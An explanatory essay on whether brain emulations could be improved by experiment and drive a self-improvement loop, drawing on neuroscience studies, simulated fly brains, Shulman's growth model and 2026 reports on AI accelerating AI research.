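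Brain size and intelligence are modestly correlated among people. *The Wisdom of Nature* (Bostrom and Sandberg, 2008) gave a correlation of about 0.33, and an update, *The Evolutionary Optimality Challenge* (Bostrom, Sandberg and van der Merwe, 2021), gave 0.4. Larger analyses have found weaker correlations. A 2015 review by Jakob Pietschnig and colleagues found 0.24, and a 2019 study of over 13,000 British adults found 0.19. A correlation of 0.24 means that brain size accounts for about 6% of the variation in test scores.

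Brain volume typically varies between people by about a tenth, so a correlation of 0.24 associates a 10% larger brain with an extra 3.6 IQ points. If size causes the difference, and if the trend continues far beyond any human brain, doubling the brain would add 36 points, enough to take an average person into the top 1%. Both assumptions are risky, but even this result lies within the human range. Anyone who expects more from added neurons has to rely on the comparison with apes, where much else changed besides the number of neurons.

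The most direct evidence comes from mice. In 1999 Joe Tsien's team at Princeton gave mice extra copies of the gene for NR2B, a part of the receptor that lets a synapse strengthen when the neurons on both sides are active. Young animals have more NR2B than adults. The altered mice still recognised an object three days after first seeing it, when ordinary mice had forgotten it, and they learned faster where to find a hidden platform in a pool of water. After a week their memory of the object was no better than normal. In 2001 Min Zhuo's group reported that such mice also reacted more strongly to lasting pain, so the change may have had drawbacks.

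In 2013 Steven Goldman, Maiken Nedergaard and colleagues at the University of Rochester transplanted precursors of human glia into the brains of newborn mice. Glia are cells that support neurons and influence their signals, and human glia are larger and more elaborate than those of mice. When the mice grew up, their synapses strengthened more readily and they learned faster in a maze and in tests of fear memory. Mice that received mouse cells did not improve, so the operation was probably not the cause.

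Both experiments show that some changes can improve a mammal's brain, but neither shows that a human brain has similar room to improve. The second improved mouse brains by adding human glia. A human emulation would already have these, unless it modeled only neurons, in which case it would have no glia to improve. The tests also measured how quickly mice learn and how long they remember, which is very different from scientific creativity.

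### Small gains and hidden costs

People have long experimented on their own brains with drugs, and the results are disappointing. A 2020 review by Carl Roberts and colleagues combined trials of three stimulants in healthy adults. Methylphenidate, sold as Ritalin, improved performance by about 0.21 standard deviations, the equivalent of three IQ points. Modafinil improved it by 0.12, and amphetamine had no clear effect. In 2023 Elizabeth Bowman and colleagues gave stimulants to 40 volunteers who were trying to pack the most valuable items into a bag with a weight limit. The drugs made the volunteers put in more effort, but they made worse choices about what to pack.

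Making a brain worse is much easier than improving it. Ordinary doses of sedatives prescribed for anxiety can stop people forming new memories. Antidepressants can alter how people respond to emotion, and one night of poor sleep disrupts learning. A small error in a learning rule might similarly impair an emulation.

A simulated drug might raise IQ by more than three points if experimenters applied it only to selected parts of the brain, as Scott Alexander suggested. But they would then have many more possible experiments to choose from, and no indication of which region to target.

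Genetic evidence supports the same conclusion. In 2018 Jeanne Savage and colleagues compared the genes of about 270,000 people and found 205 regions of the genome associated with intelligence. Their results could predict about 5% of the differences in intelligence between people. No single gene has a large effect on intelligence within the normal range. Early studies reported that a common variant of the COMT gene improves memory and reasoning, but the effect mostly disappeared when researchers pooled more studies.

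A trait that depends on very many genes has no switch for an experimenter to find. But it may have a great deal of room for improvement, for the same reason. Suppose intelligence depended on $N$ independent variants of equal effect, each present in half of all people. The number of helpful variants a person has would vary with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{N}/2$, and someone with all of them would have $N/2$ more than average, which is

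$$\frac{N/2}{\sqrt{N}/2} = \sqrt{N}$$

standard deviations above the mean. With 10,000 variants that would be 100 standard deviations. The physicist Stephen Hsu has used this kind of reasoning to argue that much more intelligent humans are possible. The effects surely stop adding up long before that point, but even a tenth of the distance would be outside anything in human history.

This argument is more useful for editing embryos than for modifying an emulation. Many of the variants probably act while the brain is growing, and a model of an adult brain needn't contain any genes. Experimenters would have to find out how each variant changes the adult brain's wiring, or simulate the brain's growth.

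The geneticist Ronald Fisher showed in 1930 why small random changes are a better bet than large ones. Picture a design as a point in a space with $n$ dimensions, one for each trait that matters, at a distance $z$ from the best possible design. A random change of size $r$ brings it closer with a probability of about

$$1-\Phi\!\left(\frac{r\sqrt{n}}{2z}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. With 100 traits, a change one tenth as large as the remaining distance helps 31% of the time. A change half as large as that distance helps 0.6% of the time, and one equal to it helps about three times in ten million.

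Nobody knows the right values for a brain, but the pattern suggests that a blind search would be difficult. Small changes often help, but only slightly, and a gain a tenth as large takes a hundred times as many sittings to detect. Experimenters can do better if they understand the brain well enough to choose promising changes. If brains are as tangled as Hanson thinks, they will choose poorly at first.

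### Why evolution has not already made the change

Bostrom and Sandberg suggest testing any proposed improvement to human beings by asking why we have not already evolved to be that way. They call this the evolutionary optimality challenge. If we can't explain why evolution failed to produce the change or selected against it, we should suspect a hidden drawback.

One good answer is that evolution may have selected against the change because of a drawback that no longer matters. Another is that evolution may have been unable to make the change. No animal could grow a silicon chip, for example, and evolution can't reach a design if every intermediate step is harmful. Bostrom and colleagues illustrate this with the human appendix, which we might be better off without. A small appendix gets infected more easily than a large one, so natural selection may keep it from shrinking away.

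Evolution can also be slow, so some useful variants may not have had time to spread. By their figures, a mutation that raises fitness by 0.1% takes 9,200 generations, or 230,000 years at 25 years a generation, to spread from one person in 10,000 to half the population. Finally, we may want something that evolution never favoured. Their example is contraception, which is useful to people but does not increase the number of their descendants.

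Emulation is unusually good at removing old costs. The brain makes up 2% of the body's mass and uses about 20% of its energy. In newborns it accounts for 60% of metabolism, and the birth canal limits the size of a baby's head. These limits fare differently in a computer:

| Limit on a living brain | In an emulation |
|---|---|
| Width of the birth canal | Gone |
| Size of the skull | Gone |
| Energy from food | Replaced by the cost of chips and electricity |
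| Danger of a long childhood | Largely gone, though the upbringing costs money |
| Conflicts between mental abilities | Mostly still there |

A larger brain therefore passes the test well, although the energy limit becomes a financial cost. The cortex has most of the brain's synapses, and storing synapses fills up the chips, so doubling the cortex would nearly double the running cost if each neuron kept the same number of connections. If each neuron instead connected to the same share of the doubled cortex, the number of synapses would quadruple.

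Conflicts between abilities are harder to escape. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that our ancestors needed to notice predators at the edge of their vision more than they needed to concentrate on a page for hours. An emulation in an office faces no predators, so its makers could safely shift the balance towards concentration. They could also add cortex for mathematics, which in a living brain might have to be taken from smell or navigation. But if the flexibility that lets synapses store new memories quickly also makes them lose old ones quickly, that conflict is part of the design and would remain in an emulation.

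The NR2B mice are a good case for the test. Young mice already have more of this receptor part, so evolution could presumably have kept the level high in adults. Perhaps it did not because a high level increases sensitivity to pain. If so, an emulation's makers might mute the pain and keep the better memory. But if the reason is that adult memories become less stable, they could not avoid that instability. Bostrom and Sandberg advise similar caution about drugs that reduce the need for sleep, because sleep does more than save energy and nobody fully understands its other functions.

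### Experiments in simulated flies

Researchers already do experiments of this kind on a simulated fly brain, and the best of them check the results against living flies. In *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024) used their model to predict the effects of switching particular neurons on or off. They then bred flies in which light activates a single type of neuron, and watched whether each fly extended its proboscis, or feeding tube. The model predicted that 11 of 106 types would trigger the movement. Ten of those 11 did, as did four of the other 95.

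The overall accuracy is less impressive than it looks, because answering "no" every time would have been right for 92 of the 106 types. The model's more impressive result was identifying 10 of the 14 types that work. It also predicted that a group of taste neurons called Ir94e would suppress feeding unless the sugar was very strong, and tests on living flies confirmed this. The result was surprising because researchers had thought these neurons attracted flies to food.

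Of 164 testable predictions, 91% agreed with the experiments, or 84% excluding the screen of 106 types. (Andregg's claim of 91% behavioural accuracy for Eon's virtual fly probably comes from this result. If so, it measures the accuracy of predictions about particular neurons, not how closely the virtual fly behaved like a real one.) The wiring mattered a great deal. Sugar activated the feeding neuron in every simulation with the real connection strengths, but in only one out of 100 when Shiu and colleagues shuffled them. The model did badly with neurons that quiet others, because all its neurons are silent until stimulated, so there is no activity for those neurons to reduce.

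In *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome*, Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues (2026) altered the brain much more drastically. They put a network of 172,433 neurons, covering a female fly's brain and nerve cord, into a simulated body and let it look for the sources of smells among walls. They didn't train any part of the network, which avoids the problem that Brunton and colleagues exposed with their worm-driven fly. The unaltered fly reached 95% of the sources. When the team shuffled the connections between neurons but kept the number each neuron has, the fly reached 18%. Without the mushroom body, a region involved in learning about smells, it reached 11%, although it still walked normally.

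The team computed a single number from the mushroom body's output that determined whether the fly approached or avoided a smell. In a simpler arena, setting this number by hand fully restored the damaged fly's success. Removing 4,608 random neurons, as many as the mushroom body contains, did far less harm than removing the mushroom body itself. The network still worked fairly well after losing a random fifth of its neurons, but it stopped working when the team removed the 1% with the most synapses. Minnick and colleagues wrote the rule for turning towards a smell themselves, so these results show how the wiring determines whether a fly approaches or avoids a smell, but not how it steers.

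Newer models are more detailed. A Chinese news report by 许 (2026), *科学家利用大脑图谱预测虚拟果蝇运动* ("Scientists use a brain map to predict a virtual fly's movement"), describes a digital fly that researchers from the Janelia campus presented in November. They connected each of its 96 leg muscles to the neurons that control it. When they activated a group of neurons running from the brain to the nerve cord, the walking fly turned left or right.

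These results are strong evidence that experiments on a simulated brain can reveal what its parts do, which would help anyone who later wanted to improve one. Schons hopes that researchers will run some experiments digitally before trying them on living tissue, for example in mental health. But the results are not yet evidence that such experiments would find improvements, because nearly every alteration made the simulated flies worse or brought them closer to real flies. The smell task left little room for improvement, since the unaltered fly already found almost everything.

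Improvements also have to be tested differently. Shiu's team could check its predictions against living flies, but an improved brain has no living original to compare it with. Experimenters would have to judge it by its performance, which can be misleading.

Minnick and colleagues tested learning in simulated flies by weakening certain synapses whenever a fly met a smell together with a punishment signal. Before training, all 20 flies went to the smell, and afterwards none did. But flies that received the punishment signal without the smell also avoided the smell afterwards, so the flies had not learned to connect the two. The cause was that two thirds of the cells that represent smells were active all the time, whereas only 5 to 10% respond to a smell in a real fly. When the team reduced the strength of one class of synapse to 15% of its original value, only the flies that had met the smell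 and the punishment together avoided the smell.

An experimenter who measured only avoidance would have recorded both versions as successes. The team caught the error because it knew what to compare. A similar error in an altered human mind might produce a copy that scores higher on every test because it has become reckless or obsessive, and it may take months of simulated life to notice.

Training each design for the task would make comparisons fairer. *Whole-Brain Connectomic Graph Model Enables Whole-Body Locomotion Control in Fruit Fly* (2026) builds the fly's wiring into a controller for a simulated body. Researchers could alter that wiring, train every version equally and see which moves best. This would be the fly's equivalent of giving each altered brain a new childhood, and it would cost very little. If a change to the wiring produced a fly that, under equal training, walked or learned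 better than any real one, that would be the first direct evidence for the kind of search Bostrom has in mind.

### Experiments on someone who may be conscious

Mineault is confident that the virtual flies are not conscious, and few people would object to removing half of a simulated fly's brain. More would object to experiments on an emulated human who could ask the experimenters to stop. Participants in *Should We Shred Whole-Brain Emulation?* disagree about much else, but its author observes that they generally find it ethically problematic to experiment on a faithful emulation.

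Researchers who expect most changes to an emulated brain to fail must also expect to create thousands of confused or frightened minds and then switch them off. The original person could consent beforehand, but that consent probably would not bind an altered copy that no longer agreed, since medical researchers normally let subjects withdraw at any time. Pausing a distressed copy immediately would limit its suffering, but researchers would then miss changes that are unpleasant at first and useful later.

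Rules that protected the copies would slow the search more than the price of chips does. Suppose a review board required a simulated month of observation for each change and allowed only one trial at a time. At five times human speed, 10,000 trials would take 164 years. Running ten at a time would cut that to about 16 years. At a thousand times human speed, 10,000 trials run one at a time would take only 300 days, but each would last 43 minutes, and human reviewers could hardly keep up.

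Experimenters could avoid some of this by working on simulated mice, or on pieces of cortex too small to be a person. These experiments might show that a change makes learning faster or steadier, but not whether it makes someone a better engineer. To test that, experimenters would eventually have to run an emulation of a whole person with the change.

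## Would the improvements feed on themselves?

If experimenters find a change that makes an emulation a better researcher, they can have copies of the improved version look for the next one. This is Bostrom's positive feedback loop. It could speed up, run steadily or die away, depending mostly on how quickly further improvements become harder to find. Nobody has measured that rate for emulations. The nearest evidence comes from AI companies, whose systems now do some of the research used to build their successors.

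### Shulman's model of emulated researchers

Carl Shulman described a simple version of the loop in *Brain Emulation and Hard Takeoff*, a 2008 response to Hanson's emulation scenario. He imagined a project whose emulations cost less to run than human engineers cost to hire. The project would have emulated engineers work on the emulation software, and computing power would limit its progress more than the supply of experts would.

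In Shulman's notation, $s$ is the project's stock of knowledge, measured in researcher-years already spent on improving the design. The project has an amount of hardware $h$, and each unit of hardware can run $e$ researchers. More knowledge makes the software more efficient, so $e$ depends on $s$. The number of researchers at work is $h$ times $e$, and knowledge grows at that rate:

$$\frac{ds}{dt} = h\,e(s).$$

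Shulman didn't specify $e(s)$, but a convenient choice is $e = e_0(s/s_0)^a$, where $s_0$ and $e_0$ are the values when the emulated researchers start work. The exponent $a$ measures how much research increases $e$. Each time accumulated research doubles, $e$ rises by a factor of $2^a$, which is about 1.4 if $a$ is 0.5 and 2.8 if $a$ is 1.5.

Suppose that the emulated researchers start out working fast enough to match the project's whole previous effort in a year. With $x = s/s_0$ and time in years, the model becomes

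$$\frac{dx}{dt} = x^a.$$

| | $a = 0.5$ | $a = 1$ | $a = 1.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| First doubling of knowledge | 0.83 years | 0.69 years | 0.59 years |
| Second doubling | 1.17 years | 0.69 years | 0.41 years |
| Third doubling | 1.66 years | 0.69 years | 0.29 years |
| First doubling with ten times the hardware | 30 days | 25 days | 21 days |

When $a$ is 0.5, knowledge keeps growing, but each doubling takes 1.4 times as long as the one before. When $a$ is 1, every doubling takes the same time. When $a$ is 1.5, each doubling takes 0.7 times as long as the one before, and knowledge in the model becomes infinite at year 2. Knowledge can't become infinite in reality, so some limit outside the equation would have to stop the process before then.

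With ten times the hardware, each case would run ten times faster but follow the same growth pattern. At $a = 0.5$, the second doubling would take 43 days, still longer than the first, and the case that reaches infinity would do so after 73 days. Shulman wrote that a tenfold increase in hardware could turn steady doubling into an immediate explosion. This is right about the speed, but with this choice of $e(s)$ the doubling would remain steady.

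His claim makes more sense if human engineers are still working on the project. If 5,000 people work alongside 50 emulated researchers, doubling $e$ increases the total effort by only 1%, so the feedback loop is too weak to notice. If the same 5,000 people work alongside 500,000 emulated researchers, doubling $e$ nearly doubles the total effort.

The starting assumption is generous given today's chips. Suppose the project had employed 2,000 people for five years, or 10,000 researcher-years. To match that in one year, it would need 10,000 emulated researchers running at human speed. All the AI chips forecast for the end of 2026 could run only a fifth of that number. Even with all those chips, the first doubling would take between three and a little over four years, depending on $a$.

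### What the model leaves out

Shulman counts research in standard researcher-years, so his equation treats a brilliant researcher as equal to some number of ordinary ones, and a thousand emulations at human speed as equal to one at a thousand times that speed. Sandberg (2010), in *Why early singularities are softer*, gives a reason to doubt that extra copies can fully replace speed. He thinks 10,000 people working for one year probably can't beat 1,000 people working on the same problem for ten, because some discoveries depend on earlier ones. Faster emulations would help more with such problems than extra copies would.

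Experiments use computing power too. Each long trial would cost millions of dollars, so a search for better brain designs could easily take most of a project's hardware. If it took 90%, the researchers would have a tenth of the hardware to run on, and every time in the table would be ten times longer. Physical work would slow the loop even more, because when a change needs checking against living tissue, adding researchers doesn't make the cells grow faster.

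Efficiency also has a ceiling. Shulman quoted Hanson's expectation that engineers would find large savings easily at first and then struggle, which means that $a$ starts high and falls. Estimates of how much computing a brain needs give a rough ceiling. Going from a five-compartment emulation to Joe Carlsmith's estimate of $10^{15}$ operations per second would raise $e$ about 14,000-fold. If $a$ stayed constant, $e$ would reach that ceiling in the model after 1.9 years at $a = 1.5$, 9.5 years at $a = 1$, and 28,000 years at $a = 0.5$.

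Even the whole 14,000-fold gain would only provide more or faster human minds, so the loop in Shulman's equation could run to its end without producing anything beyond weak superintelligence. He expected the researchers to improve their own abilities as well as lower their running costs, but the improvement in abilities is a separate and less certain assumption.

### Who would keep the gains

Hanson's main reply to such forecasts, in 2008 and since, is that no single project would make most of the improvements. Economies grow through many small innovations, which firms make in different places and then sell, license or copy. A firm that is good at one thing buys the other things it needs. He expects emulations to improve in the same way, with the whole industry improving together.

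Foresight Institute's *Singularity, part 3* reaches a similar conclusion by comparing an AI to an investor. An AI that is good at software and needs better hardware will usually gain more by selling its software skills and buying the hardware than by designing chips itself. If a laboratory pays the AI's expenses, the AI could spend all its time on self-improvement, but laboratories have limited resources.

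This argument is about who benefits, and it doesn't show that the loop would be weak. If a hundred firms share their discoveries, they draw on a common stock of knowledge, and Shulman's equation applies to the industry as a whole. Secrecy would slow everyone down, because firms would have to repeat each other's work.

Hanson's case against a runaway leader depends on how long a lead lasts. If $a$ is 1 and the firms have equal hardware, the one-year lead he expected would leave the leader with 2.7 times its rival's knowledge. If both had ten times as much hardware, the same lead would leave it with 22,000 times as much. The leader could then easily outgrow its rivals unless knowledge leaked or it chose to sell its emulations. Shulman thought a leader would have good reasons to keep improving its emulations before selling them, whereas Hanson thought the revenue would be almost irresistible.

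### Do cleverer minds design cleverer minds?

To produce strong superintelligence, a loop would have to improve the minds themselves. The usual assumption is Chalmers's proportionality thesis, that more intelligent systems are proportionately better at designing intelligent systems. If an AI 10% more intelligent than its designers can build one 10% more intelligent than itself, and each later AI does the same, intelligence doubles about every seven generations and is about a hundred times higher after 49.

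Chalmers describes several ways the thesis could fail. Intelligence might have an upper limit. Returns might diminish, so that a 10% gain leads to a 5% gain in the next generation, then 2.5%, and so on, and the total gain never exceeds about 21%. Or intelligence and design ability might not be closely linked, in which case a more intelligent system could be a better lawyer or poet without being a better designer of minds.

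That last failure is a particular worry for emulation. Progress by trial and error depends heavily on how many altered copies researchers can run, and intelligence helps only in choosing which changes to try. If brains are as hard to understand as Hanson believes, making a researcher 10% more intelligent may barely improve those choices. The thesis would become more plausible once somebody understood the brain well enough to design changes.

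The philosopher Thorstad (2024) argues in *Against the singularity hypothesis* that the leading defences of rapid self-improvement rest on inadequately supported growth assumptions. This is a fair criticism of the proportionality thesis, which Chalmers finds plausible but doesn't derive from any measurement. Deciding whether the thesis is false would require evidence about how much progress research produces.

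### Late software on plentiful hardware

Shulman and Sandberg (2010), in *Implications of a software-limited singularity*, examined forecasts that cheap hardware would soon lead to human-level AI. The weak step in these forecasts is from fast computers to the software that would make them intelligent. Sandberg notes in his summary that since 1970 computing capacity had grown a billionfold, and the number of people in computer science twentyfold, without an equally radical improvement in machine intelligence.

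Their own argument is that if software turns out to be the slow part, a hardware overhang will grow for as long as the software is delayed, so a late breakthrough should bring a sharper jump than an early one. Sandberg thought it would be hard to argue coherently for a singularity that was both late and smooth. If hardware is the slow part instead, the loop can go no faster than new hardware arrives.

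In Shulman's equation, the delay sets $h$. If an emulation's speed on a given budget doubles every three years, a project that gets its scan and functional model right twenty years after it could first afford the hardware would start with about a hundred times as much computing as it needed. At $a = 0.5$, the first doubling of knowledge would take three days instead of ten months. Sandberg noted that emulation could run into this problem if neuroscience delayed it.

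The argument applies better to emulation than to machine learning. Developers of language models could sell weaker systems, so they had a reason to buy and use more hardware at every stage. By the time a model reached human level at some task, it was already running on an enormous computer. A half-finished emulation of a person would earn much less, and nobody would build a data centre to run it. The hardware would still exist, though, because other AI companies would have bought it. An emulation's owners would have to outbid them.

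### How quickly research gets harder

In 2020 the economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb published the best-known evidence that ideas are getting harder to find. Sustaining Moore's law took 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. They estimated that research productivity across the US economy had fallen by a factor of 41 since the 1930s. Thorstad and other sceptics cite such figures against the idea that a machine's research would speed up without limit.

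But falling productivity doesn't tell us whether $a$ is above or below 1. Bloom and colleagues measure productivity as the growth rate divided by the number of researchers. In Shulman's model the growth rate of $e$ is $a$ times the number of researchers divided by $s$, so that

$$\text{research productivity} = \frac{a}{s}.$$

This falls as knowledge accumulates, whatever the value of $a$. A loop can still speed up as long as the improvements add researchers faster than the problems get harder. Transistor density rose by about 35% a year while the research effort behind it rose by about 7%, which puts $a$ at roughly 5 for computer chips. The same kind of calculation gives about 0.3 for the whole economy. Chips never improved themselves explosively, because human engineers did the research and faster chips did not produce more engineers.

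AI software probably lies between these extremes. In 2024 researchers at Epoch AI estimated the exponent for several kinds of software. Their estimate was slightly below 1 for the chess program Stockfish and above 1 for image recognition, but both were too uncertain to be decisive. Researchers also gained access to far more computing power over the same years, so crediting all the progress to their labour would overestimate $a$.

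Forethought, a research organisation in Oxford, published several papers on this question in 2025. Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden took 1.2 as their central estimate of $a$, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6. At 1.2, each doubling takes 87% as long as the one before, so growth speeds up gradually. They also assumed that $a$ would fall as software approached its physical limits. They gave about a 60% chance that, once AI could do all AI research, it would make more than three years of progress in one year, and about a 20% chance that it would make more than ten.

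The most important objection is that AI researchers need computing power to test their ideas. Suppose that research output depends on labour raised to the power $\lambda$ and on computing for experiments raised to the power $1-\lambda$. If computing stays fixed while the number of researchers grows, the model becomes

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = x^{a\lambda}.$$

With labour and computing equally important, $\lambda$ is 0.5 and growth speeds up only if $a$ is above 2. The $a = 1.5$ case, which previously reached infinity in a finite time, would now slow down, with each doubling taking 1.19 times as long as the last.

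Under this formula, researchers can still make up for a shortage of computing by thinking harder. If in fact they can't, progress stops speeding up much sooner. Davidson argued in another of the Forethought papers that they could run smaller experiments, choose them better and stop bad ones early. In 2025 Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu used data from four AI companies to test how well labour and computing can replace each other. By one method, they did so fairly easily. When Whitfill and Wu accounted for frontier experiments growing along with the models, the two hardly replaced each other.

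### AI that already works on AI

AI companies have started using AI to do AI research. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often the company's agents complete the research tasks that staff give them. In October, without human help, the agents finished 46% of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13% to 35%. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) adds that success ranged from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. Researchers may also have learned which tasks to hand over, so better agents might account for only part of the rise.

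Having good ideas matters more to the feedback loop than finishing tasks. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* reports that high-level planning was a small part of what the agents did. But The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that when staff discussed ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, they credited people, while they said OpenAI's Codex agent had helped produce key insights for training GPT-6.2 Astra. Interviewees still criticised the agents' research judgement, although one had "no confidence" of keeping an edge in ideas.

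A survey in the OpenAI report gives a hint about computing limits. To keep their agents, the median researcher would give up 40% of their team's staff or 30% of its computing power. Taken at face value, this means losing a small share of computing hurts about 1.4 times as much as losing the same share of staff. The question was hypothetical, but the answer roughly fits the assumption that labour and computing matter about equally.

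The evaluation organisation METR has made the most direct attempt to measure the effect on progress. Its staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic for *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). They estimated that since October 2025 Anthropic's models had improved on a capability index at 1.9 times the earlier rate. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the method of analysis, and was 1.4 when METR included other developers' models. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration.

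Other causes may explain some of the change. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) found faster progress on three of four measures and attributed it to reasoning models, which people could have invented without help from AI. But Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that METR was confident that growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration at Anthropic. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the 80%.

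Claude, Anthropic's model, led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February, according to The Rundown AI. If Claude did that share instantly and people did the rest at their old pace, Amdahl's formula would give an overall speed-up of only 1.35 times. For the speed-up to be close to 2 times, AI must also be making people much faster at the work they still lead.

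Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimated how much research labour would have to speed up for overall AI progress to double. Models improve through better software and more training compute, and AI mostly speeds up the software. Software progress would therefore have to go two to three times as fast. If labour and experiments matter equally to software progress, labour would have to speed up by the square of this figure, or four to nine times. Faster research has also used up the easier ideas sooner, so she puts the labour speed-up needed today at perhaps ten times. Anthropic staff informally report a speed-up of about twelve times.

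Cotra compares this to putting every researcher in a bubble where ten days pass for each day outside, which is almost exactly what emulated researchers running at ten times human speed would experience. If she is right, staffing an AI laboratory with such emulations would roughly double its rate of progress, given the same computing power for experiments. By the same formula, emulations running at a thousand times human speed would make software progress about 32 times faster and overall progress perhaps 16 to 21 times faster at first. In a July note, a researcher at METR (2026) guessed that research would go twice as fast once individual researchers were about 3.5 times as productive. Cotra's requirement is higher partly because she also counts the contribution of training compute.

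A doubled pace alone does not show that the loop will keep speeding up, because every value of $a$ allows a one-time gain when a large new workforce arrives. Each further doubling of capability would have to take less time than the last, and a year of data is too short to establish that. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, stresses that METR saw no strong diminishing returns and no bottleneck that would clearly prevent further acceleration. He also notes that the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. This is good evidence that the loop does not die away almost immediately, at least in machine learning.

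People could also choose to interrupt the loop. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has called on AI companies to slow down voluntarily and on governments to make safety rules mandatory (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*).

### From trained networks to copied brains

A self-improvement loop among emulations would start with much more expensive researchers than one among AI agents. The agents that a median OpenAI researcher used in October cost $2,400 a day at list prices. An emulation that costs $40,000 an hour would cost $320,000 for an eight-hour day, enough to pay for that researcher's agents for 133 days. Both emulations and agents would get cheaper.

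Improvements to emulations would also be harder to put into practice. When AI researchers find a better learning method, they can use it to train a new model from scratch. An emulation's owners have to work with wiring that came from a scan. They can adjust an adult brain, but deeper changes may require a new childhood, which would set a minimum length for each generation. Suppose each generation were 10% more intelligent than the last, as in the simplest version of Chalmers's thesis. At five times human speed, each upbringing would take four years, and doubling intelligence would take about 29 years. At a thousand times human speed, doubling would take less than two months.

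Machine-learning researchers can also change a network however they like, as long as it scores well on tests. Engineers making an emulation more efficient have to preserve a particular person's mind, which rules out many shortcuts.

Emulation has an advantage over machine learning here because most experiments on an emulation consist of running it, so anything that reduces the computing power it needs also reduces what the experiments need. Each gain in $e$ would let the same hardware run more emulated researchers and more experiments, making computing less of a bottleneck than the formula with $\lambda$ suggests. AI researchers get some of this benefit too, but they tend to use it to build larger models, which need larger experiments.

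Emulated researchers would also bring human judgement about which ideas are worth pursuing, which OpenAI's staff still find weak in their agents. That judgement would probably be most useful in ordinary AI research, since trained networks are cheaper to run and easier to change than emulated brains. How much the researchers could add depends on whether AI still lacks that judgement when the first emulation runs, which is at least two decades away on Schons's dates.
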